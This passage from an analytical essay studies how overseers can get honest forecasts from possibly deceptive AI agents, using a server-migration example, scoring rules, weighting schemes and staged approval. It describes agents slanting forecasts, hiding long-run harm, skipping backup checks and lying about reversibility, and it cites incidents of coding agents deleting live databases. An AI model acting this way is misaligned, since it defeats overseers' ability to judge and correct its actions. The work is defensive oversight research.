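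Suppose the overseer believes the more favourable forecast for each option. If one forecaster falsely gives the patch a 95% risk of failure and its rival honestly says 40%, the overseer applies the patch and the liar loses about 0.30 points to its rival. If both say 95%, the overseer replaces the software and both score zero. Lying together is unstable, because either forecaster could have gained 0.30 points by telling the truth. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the overseer picks the best action and gets honest forecasts about it, and that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scoring can achieve this.

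In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson deliberately let training reward forecasts for influencing the decision. Ordinary training produced the most accurate forecasts for whichever action was chosen, but accuracy across all the actions fell sharply and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy across all the actions and the decision-maker's results both kept improving. Zero-sum training also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and one version did so faster than taking away the reward for manipulating.

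The proof assumes that the forecasters share the same information and care only about their scores. Two copies of the server agent might both want the new software approved. Each would give up the 0.30 points it could win by exposing the other if it valued approval more than those points.

Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with experts who care about the decision. In its scheme, the decision-maker compensates an expert for decisions the expert dislikes, until the expert has no reason to prefer one over another. To set the compensation, the decision-maker needs some idea of how much the expert values each decision. That may be possible with a human consultant whose investments are known, but an overseer who knew this much about a deceptive system's aims would already have uncovered most of the deception.

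### Forecasts that help bring about what they predict

A forecast can change the outcome even when nobody is choosing between actions. For example, forecasts of inflation affect what people buy, which affects inflation. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this "performative prediction" in 2020.

Suppose a widely read forecaster announces the chance that the vendor will drop the server firm's log format. If the figure is below 50%, customers stay and the true chance is 30%. If it is higher, customers leave and the true chance rises to 95%. Forecasts of 30% and 95% would both be correct once published. But the average squared error is 0.21 for the 30% forecast and about 0.05 for the 95% forecast, so a forecaster rewarded for accuracy would announce 95% and drive the customers away.

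Developers may produce such a forecaster by accident. Hudson points out that selecting between models can produce one even if training never accounts for a forecast's influence. A company that kept whichever model had the lowest error each year would favour models that made events more predictable. A model trained only on historical data might also start to exploit its influence once people acted on its forecasts.

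One response is to ask for a separate forecast for each action the overseer might take. This stops a forecast from influencing the outcome through the overseer's choice, but it brings back the problem of rejected actions.

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke suggested another approach in 2017, the counterfactual oracle. The system writes a forecast, and a random device occasionally hides it from everyone. Training scores the system only on the hidden forecasts, which can't have influenced anything. If customers stay when there is no published forecast, the system scores best by saying 30%. It gives the same answer when people will read the forecast, because it doesn't know in advance which forecasts the device will hide.

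The answer describes what would happen if nobody read the forecast, which may not be what the overseer is asking about. If the administrator rejects proposals by default when no forecast is available, the hidden forecasts provide no evidence about what happens after approval. The overseer would again have to approve some proposals at random.

### How far ahead these remedies reach

All of these remedies need results to score, which limits their use for long-run forecasts.

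| Remedy | Immediate | Task | Long-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying every option on a test copy | Yes | Partly | No |
| Occasional random choice | Yes, if mistakes are harmless | Yes, but slowly | Hardly ever |
| A share in the results | Yes | Yes, if the adviser can't alter the measurement | Only if a payment years away still matters |
| Rival forecasters | Yes | Yes | Only if a score years away still matters |
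| Hidden forecasts | Yes, if the action happens anyway | Yes, but slowly | Hardly ever |

If an agent proposes 200 commands a day, an overseer who goes against the forecast 5% of the time gets about ten tests a day. With four migrations a year, the same rule produces one test every five years, and each test takes another two years to resolve. Hiding 1% of the migration forecasts would produce one score every 25 years.

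A forecaster can avoid this wait by learning from migrations that finished long ago. Its forecasts can't have influenced those results, so it can't make them easier to predict. It still has to apply what it learned to new cases, and its training must not give it a reason to slant its forecasts about them.

### Training that ignores the effects of forecasts

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design based on this idea, called Scientist AI. Its central component, the Predictor, gives probabilities for statements about the world. In training, the correct answer is the Bayesian posterior, the probability reached by starting with a broad set of possible explanations, favouring the simpler ones, and updating on a fixed body of data. This answer depends only on the starting assumptions and the data, so nothing that happens after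 someone reads a forecast can change it.

Training is consequence-invariant if it never favours a version of the Predictor because of what its forecasts bring about. Developers therefore can't reward good results or choose between saved versions by how accurate each one was after release. The Predictor still learns to forecast the effects of actions, including the effects of publishing its own forecasts. Later observations can become data for a new training run, but they can't affect the current one. MONA, by contrast, rewards the agent for winning the overseer's approval.

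The formal definition requires training to treat equally likely futures alike. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the chance of moving up equals the published forecast when that forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in this range is correct once published, so a forecaster could steer the number without ever being inaccurate. To steer it towards +5, the forecaster would have to push upwards from both +3 and −3. A consequence-invariant Predictor can't do this, because any upward push at −3 requires an equal downward push at +3. The condition doesn't rule out all steering, though, because the Predictor could still push the number towards zero from both sides.

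If several forecasts would be correct once published, as 30% and 95% would be in the vendor example, ordinary software outside the Predictor chooses between them by rules that people can inspect. For example, it could pick the forecast that leads to less harm.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that consequence-invariance is hard to verify from a system's behaviour. It would also be hard for a company to maintain. A firm whose latest Predictor performed badly for customers would have reason to revert to an earlier version or change the design, and repeated choices like this would select Predictors for the effects of their forecasts.

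### Separating claims from facts

A system that learns by imitating human writing may also imitate the motives behind it. Bengio and colleagues therefore label each piece of training data as either a factual observation, such as a measurement or a proven theorem, or a claim made by a particular source at a particular time. *AI SAFETY* (Lu and Bengio, 2026) gives the example of a company stating that its product is safe. The data record only that the company said so, and the Predictor must infer from all the evidence whether the product is safe.

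Whenever a source makes a claim, training must include the claim's truth among the possible explanations for why the source made it. This gives the Predictor practice at judging facts that nobody has observed directly. If the old backups are failing, that one fact could explain the error messages, a customer's complaint and the server agent's report. Bengio and colleagues assume that explanations like this will usually work better than ones that treat each statement separately, and they want developers to test the assumption.

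The same labels would help with the server agent's reports. "The agent says the last three restore tests failed" is evidence about the backups, and its strength depends on how reliable the agent has been. Measurements are harder to label, because a log file that looks like a direct observation is really another claim by the agent if the agent can alter the logging software. Someone has to notice this and label the log as a claim.

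### The harm threshold

The Predictor only estimates how likely a specified harm is if the system acts and if it doesn't. A separate guardrail blocks the action if the difference is too large. The paper defines this rule for releasing a forecast, but extends it to other actions that have a safe alternative. Lu and Bengio describe using this approach to check a software patch for the risk of interrupting an essential service or creating a new security weakness.

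The guardrail measures the difference in log-odds. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Suppose the firm has a 5% chance of losing its audit trail with the old software, and the guardrail blocks any increase of 1 or more:

| Risk without the action | Risk with the action | Increase in log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 1.56 | Blocked |
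| 5% | 8% | 0.50 | Allowed |
| 40% | 60% | 0.81 | Allowed |

The last row shows a drawback of this measure. The guardrail can allow an action that adds 20 percentage points to an already high risk, although it blocks one that adds 15 points to a low risk.

Small increases can also add up. If ten approvals each raised the log-odds by 0.5 and the effects accumulated, the risk would rise from 1% to about 60% without any single approval reaching the limit. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit on the total risk over the whole deployment. They say developers must separately establish that the limit on each decision keeps the total risk below this second limit.

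### How the safety bound works

Training might still produce a Predictor that underestimates harm. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would push the total risk above the second limit. They bound the chance of ending up with one in three steps:

1. Consider all the Predictors that random starting settings could produce, and group them by how far their answers are from the correct ones overall.
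2. Find the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. Call this R.
3. Let C be the largest factor by which training could increase the dangerous share within a group. At any point in training, the chance of having a dangerous Predictor is then at most C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most their product, one in a million. The argument depends on whether both numbers are actually small, and neither can be calculated directly in practice.

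R could be small because serious harm would require many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each error and the errors were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make them all. This figure is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a neural network applies what it has learned to every conversation, so one learned mistake, such as treating a reassuring tone as a sign of safety, could cause all 10,000 errors. R might then be closer to 1%.

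The argument for a small C is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. This is plausible if developers follow the rules, though it doesn't show how large an accidental effect could be. The argument also depends on nobody having slanted the starting assumptions or the data, and on even a perfect Predictor keeping the total risk within the limit.

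The bound is least useful when a decision depends on a single forecast. It covers harms that require many errors or very large ones, but the server agent's proposal would pass after one moderate error, such as the Predictor reporting a 20% risk as 8%. Errors of that size needn't be rare.

### What the argument leaves out

Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They also leave open whether the data are enough to reveal the relevant hazards. If no record shows that this kind of logging software can miss scheduled jobs, even a Predictor with no motive to deceive might report 8%, and the overseer would approve the migration.

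This matters most for long-run forecasts. Training doesn't have to wait two years for a result, so it can protect the forecaster's incentives at any horizon. But the design's accuracy depends on the assumption that the causes of future events also operated in the past. That assumption is reasonable for disk failures, which have a long history, but less helpful for predicting the behaviour of a new kind of agent that has never had the chance to erase its own audit trail.

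The guarantee also doesn't cover people who misuse the Predictor, groups of Predictors that interact, or agents built around one. A Predictor might know something it can't express in words. Bengio and colleagues try to limit this by making the Predictor state the intermediate claims behind its forecasts and give each one a probability, but they accept that this only partly solves the problem.

The paper sets out requirements but doesn't provide a finished method for separating claims from facts in real data. The full design wouldn't start from an existing language model, but Bengio and colleagues suggest that retraining one on labelled data could show whether the approach improves safety and reasoning. They also propose testing the bound by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar overall error. The search would refute the claim that R is small if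 it found many, but it couldn't prove the claim even if it found none.

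## How much weight each horizon should get

An overseer could choose the weights that give a deceiver the least leverage. If the weights must add up to 1, total leverage is lowest when each weight is inversely proportional to its forecast's distortability. For the earlier δ values of 0.2, 1 and 4, those weights are 0.80 for the immediate forecast, 0.16 for the task forecast and 0.04 for the long-run forecast. Total leverage is then 0.16, compared with about 1.10 for the first set of weights in the leverage table and 0.43 for the second.

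These weights would be terrible because they let one point of immediate benefit offset 20 points of long-run harm. An agent could get approval to erase the audit logs just to free some disk space. If the weights didn't have to add up to 1, the overseer could eliminate leverage by setting them all to zero, but it would then be ignoring the forecasts. Leverage measures how much a lie can change the decision and leaves out how much an honest forecast can improve it.

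### How far to discount a forecast

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) analyses this trade-off for a single signal. A search engine, for example, is meant to rank websites by relevance, but it can only use text that each site's owner can tailor to the ranking formula. The decision-maker multiplies the signal by a weight w and adds a constant. If w is 1, they take differences between signals at face value, and if w is 0, they ignore them.

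As in the leverage model, a system shifts its forecast by wδ. The constant corrects for the average shift, so only the unpredictable part of the distortion destroys information. Let k be the spread (standard deviation) of δ across systems, divided by the spread of the true values. (This k is unrelated to the earlier one, which measured how far an early fact moves a later forecast.) If a system's δ is unrelated to the true value of its proposal, the overseer's average squared error, in units of the variance of the true values, is

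(1 − w)² + k²w⁴

The first term is the error from discounting. With a weight of 0.6, the overseer misses 40% of every real difference between proposals. The second term is the error from unpredictable lies. The weight determines both how far systems shift the forecast and how much that shift counts, so this error contains the weight squared, and squaring the error gives the fourth power.

Extending this to three horizons requires more assumptions than Frankel and Kartik make. Suppose that a proposal's total value is the sum of its immediate, task and long-run values, that these values vary independently, and that skill at distorting one forecast is independent of skill at distorting the others. The overseer can then apply the formula to each horizon separately, and the weights needn't add up to 1. The values of k below are illustrative.

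| Forecast | k | Best weight | Error at best weight | Error at face value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Task | 1 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Long-run | 3 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 9.00 |

Ignoring a forecast gives an error of 1. Taking the long-run forecast at face value gives an error of 9, while giving it a weight of a third reduces the error to a little over 0.5.

The best weight also depends on how much the true values vary. In the earlier example, half of all systems had a δ of 0 and half had a δ of 8, so the spread of δ was 4. If true long-run values have a spread of 1⅓ points, k is 3. If that spread triples to 4 points, k falls to 1 and the best weight rises to 0.59. Restarting an application has much the same long-run effect every time, so an overseer loses little by discounting forecasts about it. Replacing the audit software could turn out very well or very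 badly, so the same agent's long-run forecast about it may deserve more weight, although it is no easier to check.

This holds only if the system's own stake doesn't also grow. A system that cares three times as much about approval behaves as if every δ were three times larger, which brings k back to 3. A deceptive agent might well care more about the audit software than about a restart.

The best weights also depend on the independence assumptions. Suppose the true task and long-run values have the same spread, and systems skilled at distorting one forecast are equally skilled at distorting the other. The errors in the two forecasts then add up instead of partly cancelling, and the best weights fall from 0.59 and 0.33 to about 0.52 and 0.26.

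Dishonest systems may also tend to make worse proposals. If the correlation between a system's δ and the true value is −0.5, Frankel and Kartik's formula lowers the best long-run weight from 0.33 to 0.25 but raises the best immediate weight from 0.91 to 1. Lies by the worst systems narrow the reported gap between good and bad proposals. A higher weight widens that gap again when distortion is mild, but mainly encourages more lying when distortion is severe.

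### Sticking to the weight

An overseer who adopted the best long-run weight, one-third, would soon have a reason to abandon it. At that weight, systems distort less, so their forecasts become more reliable. If the overseer could compare those forecasts with the truth, they would find that a one-point difference between two forecasts corresponded on average to a real difference of half a point. That would seem to justify raising the weight to one-half, but systems would respond by distorting more.

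If the overseer can't commit to a weight in advance, the only stable weight is one that the resulting forecasts justify. For the three horizons, the stable weights are about 0.95, 0.68 and 0.40, all higher than the best weights. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is always below the stable one when the decision-maker cares only about the undistorted value. At the stable weight, the overseer is already making the best use of the forecasts it receives, so relying on them slightly less adds almost no error, while the resulting drop in lying reduces error noticeably. Lowering the long-run weight from 0.40 to 0.33 reduces the error due to poor information from 0.60 to 0.50 and adds only about 0.06 in error from underusing the information that remains.

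An overseer that keeps updating the weight may never reach the stable value. Suppose it starts by taking long-run forecasts at face value. The resulting lies are so large that the data justify a weight of only 0.10. At that weight, systems lie very little, and the new data justify 0.92. If the overseer switches fully to the new estimate each time, the weight eventually alternates between about 0.13 and 0.87. Smaller adjustments would let it settle near 0.40. Björkegren and colleagues found a similar problem in simulations of companies that periodically retrain their scoring models, where the process could converge slowly or not at all.

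The overseer would have to guess k for two-year forecasts, because it would take years to get the data to estimate it even once. Trusting the forecasts too much is worse than trusting them too little. If the overseer assumes k is 1 when it is really 3, it uses a weight of 0.59 and gets an error of 1.26, which is worse than ignoring the forecast. If it assumes k is 3 when it is really 1, the error is 0.46, compared with 0.29 if it had guessed correctly.

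Competition makes commitment harder. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that deliberately underuses credit data loses business to banks that don't, even if lending would be more accurate with all of them underusing it. A firm reviewing AI agents could face the same pressure when a discounted forecast favours a profitable proposal. In training, a fixed formula can apply the same weights to millions of decisions, so commitment may be easier there than for an administrator who has just read a persuasive case for an exception.

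### Hiding the parts of the score

An organisation that can't commit to a decision rule may still be able to control what the decision-maker sees. Suppose a review team combines the agent's forecasts into one score and shows only that score to the administrator who gives approval. Ball shows that this usually produces more accurate decisions than revealing every forecast. The administrator might want to give more weight to a forecast that the team has discounted, but can't tell from the score how much that forecast contributed.

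The administrator will follow the score only if it is right on average, so if the team underweights some forecasts to discourage lying, it has to overweight others. Underweighting and overweighting are relative to the weights the administrator would choose after seeing every forecast and knowing how the scoring rule had affected the lies.

Take two forecasts of the same quality that are equally accurate when honest, and suppose distortability varies twice as much for the second as for the first. Solving Ball's example with these values gives:

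| Arrangement | Weight on first | Weight on second | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator sees both forecasts | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.377 |
| Administrator sees only the score | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.376 |
| Administrator commits to fixed weights | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.375 |

The score moves weight from the second forecast to the first, while full commitment allows lower weights on both. The gains are tiny here, so a firm with this much uncertainty might reasonably decide that hiding the details isn't worth the trouble. The gains would be larger if distortability varied more.

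The score doesn't always underweight the long-run forecast, because a very inaccurate forecast already gets so little weight that systems have little reason to distort it. When the honest errors in different forecasts are unrelated, Ball ranks each forecast by cubing the spread of its honest errors and dividing by the spread of its distortability. The lower this ratio, the more the score underweights the forecast. If the long-run forecast has twice the task forecast's spread in honest errors and four times its spread in distortability, its ratio is twice as high, and the score overweights it.

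The result is also less useful when forecasts at different horizons measure different things. Ball can move weight between forecasts because both are evidence about the same quality. But an overseer can't learn whether the agent will be able to hide its commands in two years by checking whether the nightly backups run. If the overseer discounts the long-run forecast, that information is lost.

### Results borrowed from the future

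In the cases so far, a lie has only made the overseer's estimate less accurate. An agent can also improve its short-run results for real, by doing damage that appears later. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) describes this problem in companies whose managers care partly about today's share price. Investors use this year's earnings to predict later ones, and managers can raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's, for instance by cutting customer service or charging more to customers who will eventually leave.

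Investors can't see how much a manager has borrowed from future earnings, but they know it happens and subtract the amount they expect. They aren't fooled, but managers do it anyway because investors would still subtract the usual amount from a manager who held back, making that manager look worse than they really were.

In Stein's model, the manager keeps borrowing until one more dollar this year costs next year's earnings

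(1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

Here r is the discount rate, π is the share of their stock the manager plans to sell at today's price, and α is the weight investors give this year's earnings when predicting later ones. The manager will give up more future earnings to raise current ones when α is higher. With r and π both at 10%, the manager will give up as much as $1.83 next year for an extra dollar now if α is 0.5, and $1.34 if α is 0.1. The efficient limit is $1.10.

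The server agent could make the nightly backup finish sooner by skipping the slow check that each copy can be read. An overseer who expected this could discount the improvement in speed, but the firm would still have unreadable backups. An overseer who expects a lie can correct for it and recover the true information, but correcting for a sacrifice like this one doesn't undo the harm.

Managers cut the investments that outsiders can't see. They spare a new factory because it appears in the accounts, but cut time spent on customers because it looks like an ordinary expense. Stein concludes that accounting data can't rule out this short-sightedness, since managers are least likely to cut the investments that accounts record best. A dashboard that tracks the server agent's maintenance work would likewise miss neglect of any maintenance it doesn't record well.

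Some evidence suggests that companies behave this way. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* cites surveys in which firms demanded higher returns from new investments than their cost of capital justified, and passed up profitable investments to meet earnings targets. Economists who favour market pressure reply that it also stops managers from wasting money on pet projects. The same concern applies to AI agents, because an agent judged only on its long-run promises could justify almost any expense.

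The weights can also change what an agent chooses to work on. In *Growth versus Margins* (Aghion and Stein, 2008), managers pursue either sales growth or profit margins, depending on which investors are watching. Investors in turn have reason to watch whichever one managers are pursuing, and this feedback can cause large swings even when nothing else changes.

All this weakens the case for the accuracy weights. Frankel and Kartik take the true value as given, whereas an agent can search for plans that suit the overseer's formula. With a task weight of 0.59 and a long-run weight of 0.33, the overseer will accept a loss of up to 1.8 long-run points for one extra task point, even when every forecast is honest. An agent rewarded for approvals would learn to find such trades. (The optimisation horizon can have a similar effect during training by determining which later costs count.)

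### Discounting promises but not warnings

A weighted sum discounts predicted benefits and harms alike, but the overseer may want to treat them differently. For example, suppose the server agent makes three proposals. The marks show each proposal's true value to the firm.

| Proposal | Immediate | Task | Long-run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast logging software that misses some commands | +1 | +3 | −9 | −5 |
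| A copy of the logs that the agent can't alter | −1 | −1 | +6 | +4 |
| A scheduling tool with no lasting benefit | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The overseer should approve only the log copy. Suppose it approves any proposal with a score above zero, and the agent can distort forecasts with the earlier δ values. For simplicity, suppose also that the overseer doesn't correct for lies it expects. The next table shows the smallest penalty the agent must accept to get each of the two bad proposals approved under six rules, calculated with the earlier formula. It also shows whether the overseer approves the log copy under each rule when the forecasts are honest.

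| Rule | Penalty to get the logging software approved | Log copy | Penalty to get the scheduling tool approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least leverage (0.80, 0.16, 0.04) | 0 | Rejected | 0.08 |
| Face value (1, 1, 1) | 2.4 | Approved | 0.10 |
| Accuracy weights (0.91, 0.59, 0.33) | 0.04 | Approved | 0.18 |
| Long-run veto | 6.1 | Rejected | 0.42 |
| Every forecast capped at ±3 | 0 | Approved | 0.10 |
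| Accuracy weights, but full weight on long-run harm | 4.4 | Approved | 0.18 |

A system that values approval at 1 will lie whenever the penalty is below 1. If the forecasts are taken at face value, the penalty is too high for the system to lie to get the logging software approved. The accuracy weights reduce that penalty to almost nothing, because discounting the long-run forecast also discounts the warning it contains. But they also make it harder for the agent to get the scheduling tool approved, since its promises of lasting benefits count for less.

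Under a veto rule, the immediate and task forecasts alone must justify a proposal, and the long-run forecast can only block it. Here it blocks anything below −2. Promising enormous long-run benefits therefore doesn't help the agent get a proposal approved. To get the logging software approved, the agent must hide seven points of harm from the long-run forecast, because good short-run scores can't offset a bad long-run one.

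The rule also rejects the log copy, whose benefits all lie in the long run. An overseer who relied on the rule would never approve a security investment that did more harm than good in the short run. The veto may also be weaker than it looks, because the penalty falls from 6.1 to 2.7 if misreporting one early fact by a point moves the long-run forecast by five, as in the earlier example of the missing program.

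The agent shouldn't make the forecast used to approve its own proposal. If an independent team holds the veto, the agent's long-run forecast can count against the proposal but never for it, so an optimistic forecast doesn't directly help the agent. The agent can still mislead the team through the facts it supplies. It could also invent long-run dangers in a rival proposal, and if the overseer rejected that proposal, nobody would test the warning.

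The overseer therefore needs a standard of evidence for vetoes. Take the earlier values of +10 for a harmless change and −100 for a disaster, and suppose a proposal carries either a 5% or a 20% risk of disaster. On average, blocking a 5% proposal forfeits 4.5, and approving a 20% proposal loses 12. A veto makes sense only if the overseer thinks the proposal has more than about a 27% chance of being the 20% kind.

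To guard against a very large lie, the overseer could cap how much any one forecast of benefits counts toward the decision. If the cap also applied to harms, it would turn the logging software's −9 into −3, and the overseer would approve it without the agent having to lie. With only long-run benefits capped, at +3, the log copy still passes with a total of +1, and the logging software is as hard to get approved as when forecasts are taken at face value.

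The drawback is that the overseer can no longer tell a good long-run investment from an excellent one. Frankel and Kartik mention a similar loss of information in exams, where students bunch at the maximum mark.

The last rule in the table applies a one-sided discount, giving less weight to long-run promises but full weight to long-run harm. It does well on all three proposals, but three invented examples are weak evidence. It would also make the overseer too cautious when honest forecasts are often far off, because it would count mistaken warnings in full but discount mistaken reassurances. Like the veto, it gives a lot of influence to a false warning about a rival's proposal. These drawbacks seem acceptable for decisions where long-run harm could be severe and hard to repair.

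### Approval in stages

The overseer may be able to put off relying on the long-run forecast. It could approve the migration in stages, first running the new software beside the old on one server for a month, then extending it to the other servers, and only later retiring the old software. Each stage would depend mainly on forecasts that can be checked before the next stage begins.

The benefit can be large. Suppose the trial reveals any fault, and going back to the old software is free if it works. Let p be the risk of disaster without a way back, and q the chance that going back fails. The overseer gains 10 if the software is harmless, gets 0 if it is faulty and the firm goes back in time, and loses 100 if it is faulty and going back fails. The proposal is worth

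10(1 − p) − 100pq

At a 20% risk, the expected value of approving is −12 if the action can't be reversed, as before, and +8 if it can always be reversed. The overseer should approve whenever the risk p is below 1/(1 + 10q), where q is the chance that reversal fails. This limit is still 9% if reversal is impossible, but it rises to 17% if reversal fails half the time and to 67% if it fails 5% of the time.

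The forecast most worth distorting is now whether the proposal can still be undone. Suppose the honest estimates are a 20% risk of disaster and a 50% chance that going back would fail. The proposal is worth −2, so the overseer should reject it. If the agent persuades the overseer that going back would fail only 5% of the time, the proposal appears to be worth +7, and the overseer would approve it without the agent having to lie about the 20% risk of disaster.

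The agent can also reuse the lie, since the overseer asks the same question at every stage. The lie may go unnoticed for a long time, because nobody learns whether the firm can go back until someone tries. If the firm first tries after a serious fault, the overseer discovers the lie too late.

Before its action is approved, a deceptive agent gains by forecasting that the action can be reversed, but once it has acted, it gains by claiming the opposite if it wants the change to last. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, then told its user, Jason Lemkin, that restoring the earlier version wouldn't work. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin restored the data manually and thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known that restoring it was possible. Nothing in the report suggests that the agent wanted the database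 to stay deleted, but a user who believed its claim would have given up on recovering the data.

### How well anyone can forecast reversibility

People got this forecast wrong in both directions after the PocketOS deletion. The database ran on Railway, a cloud platform whose dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion. The agent instead used Railway's programming interface, where deletions took effect immediately. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* explains that the agent used an access token it had found on the user's machine, and that the token covered the customer's whole account. An overseer who knew only the dashboard would have thought the deletion could be undone.

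After the deletion, the loss looked permanent because the backups appeared unavailable and Railway's first messages suggested that it couldn't recover them. Within days Railway restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters. It has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the programming interface, according to its announcement, *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

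One remedy is to classify an agent's tools in advance rather than rely on the agent to judge whether an action can be undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats the share of a task's actions that can be undone as a property of the tools, known before the work begins. The agent's arguments can't change a fixed list. But the list may be wrong, and the PocketOS case shows that the same action can be reversible through one tool and irreversible through another.

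*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools that AI agents use into five classes of reversibility. The draft ratings differed from the tools' own labels in 118 of the 481 cases where the two could be compared, or about a quarter. An AI-assisted reviewer approved 148 ratings, but only 75 matched the draft, so the new classes are not yet a reliable standard either.

Even so, the classes proved useful in a guard that Waghmare and Sufi tested on recorded agent runs. The guard required approval for the relevant action in all 29 runs where they could trace an attack to a particular action, compared with 18 for a rule that only distinguished reading from writing. The extra protection added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. They also tried undoing changes to files and databases. Success depended on what state the system had saved beforehand, what had changed since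 and which recovery method they used, which a label assigned before the task can't fully capture.

*POLAR* (2026) accounts for some of these conditions. It gives an action full credit if another action exactly reverses it, partial credit if the reversal loses something, and none if the action has effects outside the system. Some reversals count only if a condition still holds, for example that a deadline hasn't passed. For comparison, it tests a simpler method in which a language model labels the action "reversible" or "irreversible" based on the tool's name and settings.

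An overseer has reason to distrust a model's one-word answer, at least about physical tasks. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) asked models that process images and text whether simulated robots had reached a state they couldn't recover from, and the models' answers had almost no predictive value. The information was in the models, since a simple classifier trained on their internal image representations predicted failure well. But such classifiers didn't transfer to different kinds of tasks, so an overseer couldn't rely on one for a new type of action.

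The better test is to undo the action while little depends on it. The server overseer could switch back to the old software at the end of each stage and restore a file, which would test the reversibility forecast within a day. The old software should keep recording in the meantime, on a machine the agent can't reach. Comparing the two sets of logs would show that the new software misses scheduled jobs, even if the agent left that program off its list.

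A successful rehearsal shows only that the firm could go back that day. Going back gets harder as staff build new tools around the new log format and the contract for the old software runs out. The overseer should rehearse again before each stage and treat any step that would prevent going back as a separate decision. Otherwise, an agent might present cancelling the old contract as routine tidying up.

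Staging can't expose harm that appears only after the old software is gone. An agent that planned to misuse a gap in the logs could behave honestly until then. The firm could keep both systems for the full two years, but if that uses 0.3 points a month, it would take up 7.2 of the 8 points the migration was worth. Eventually the overseer has to either keep losing points or retire the old software and rely on the long-run forecast.
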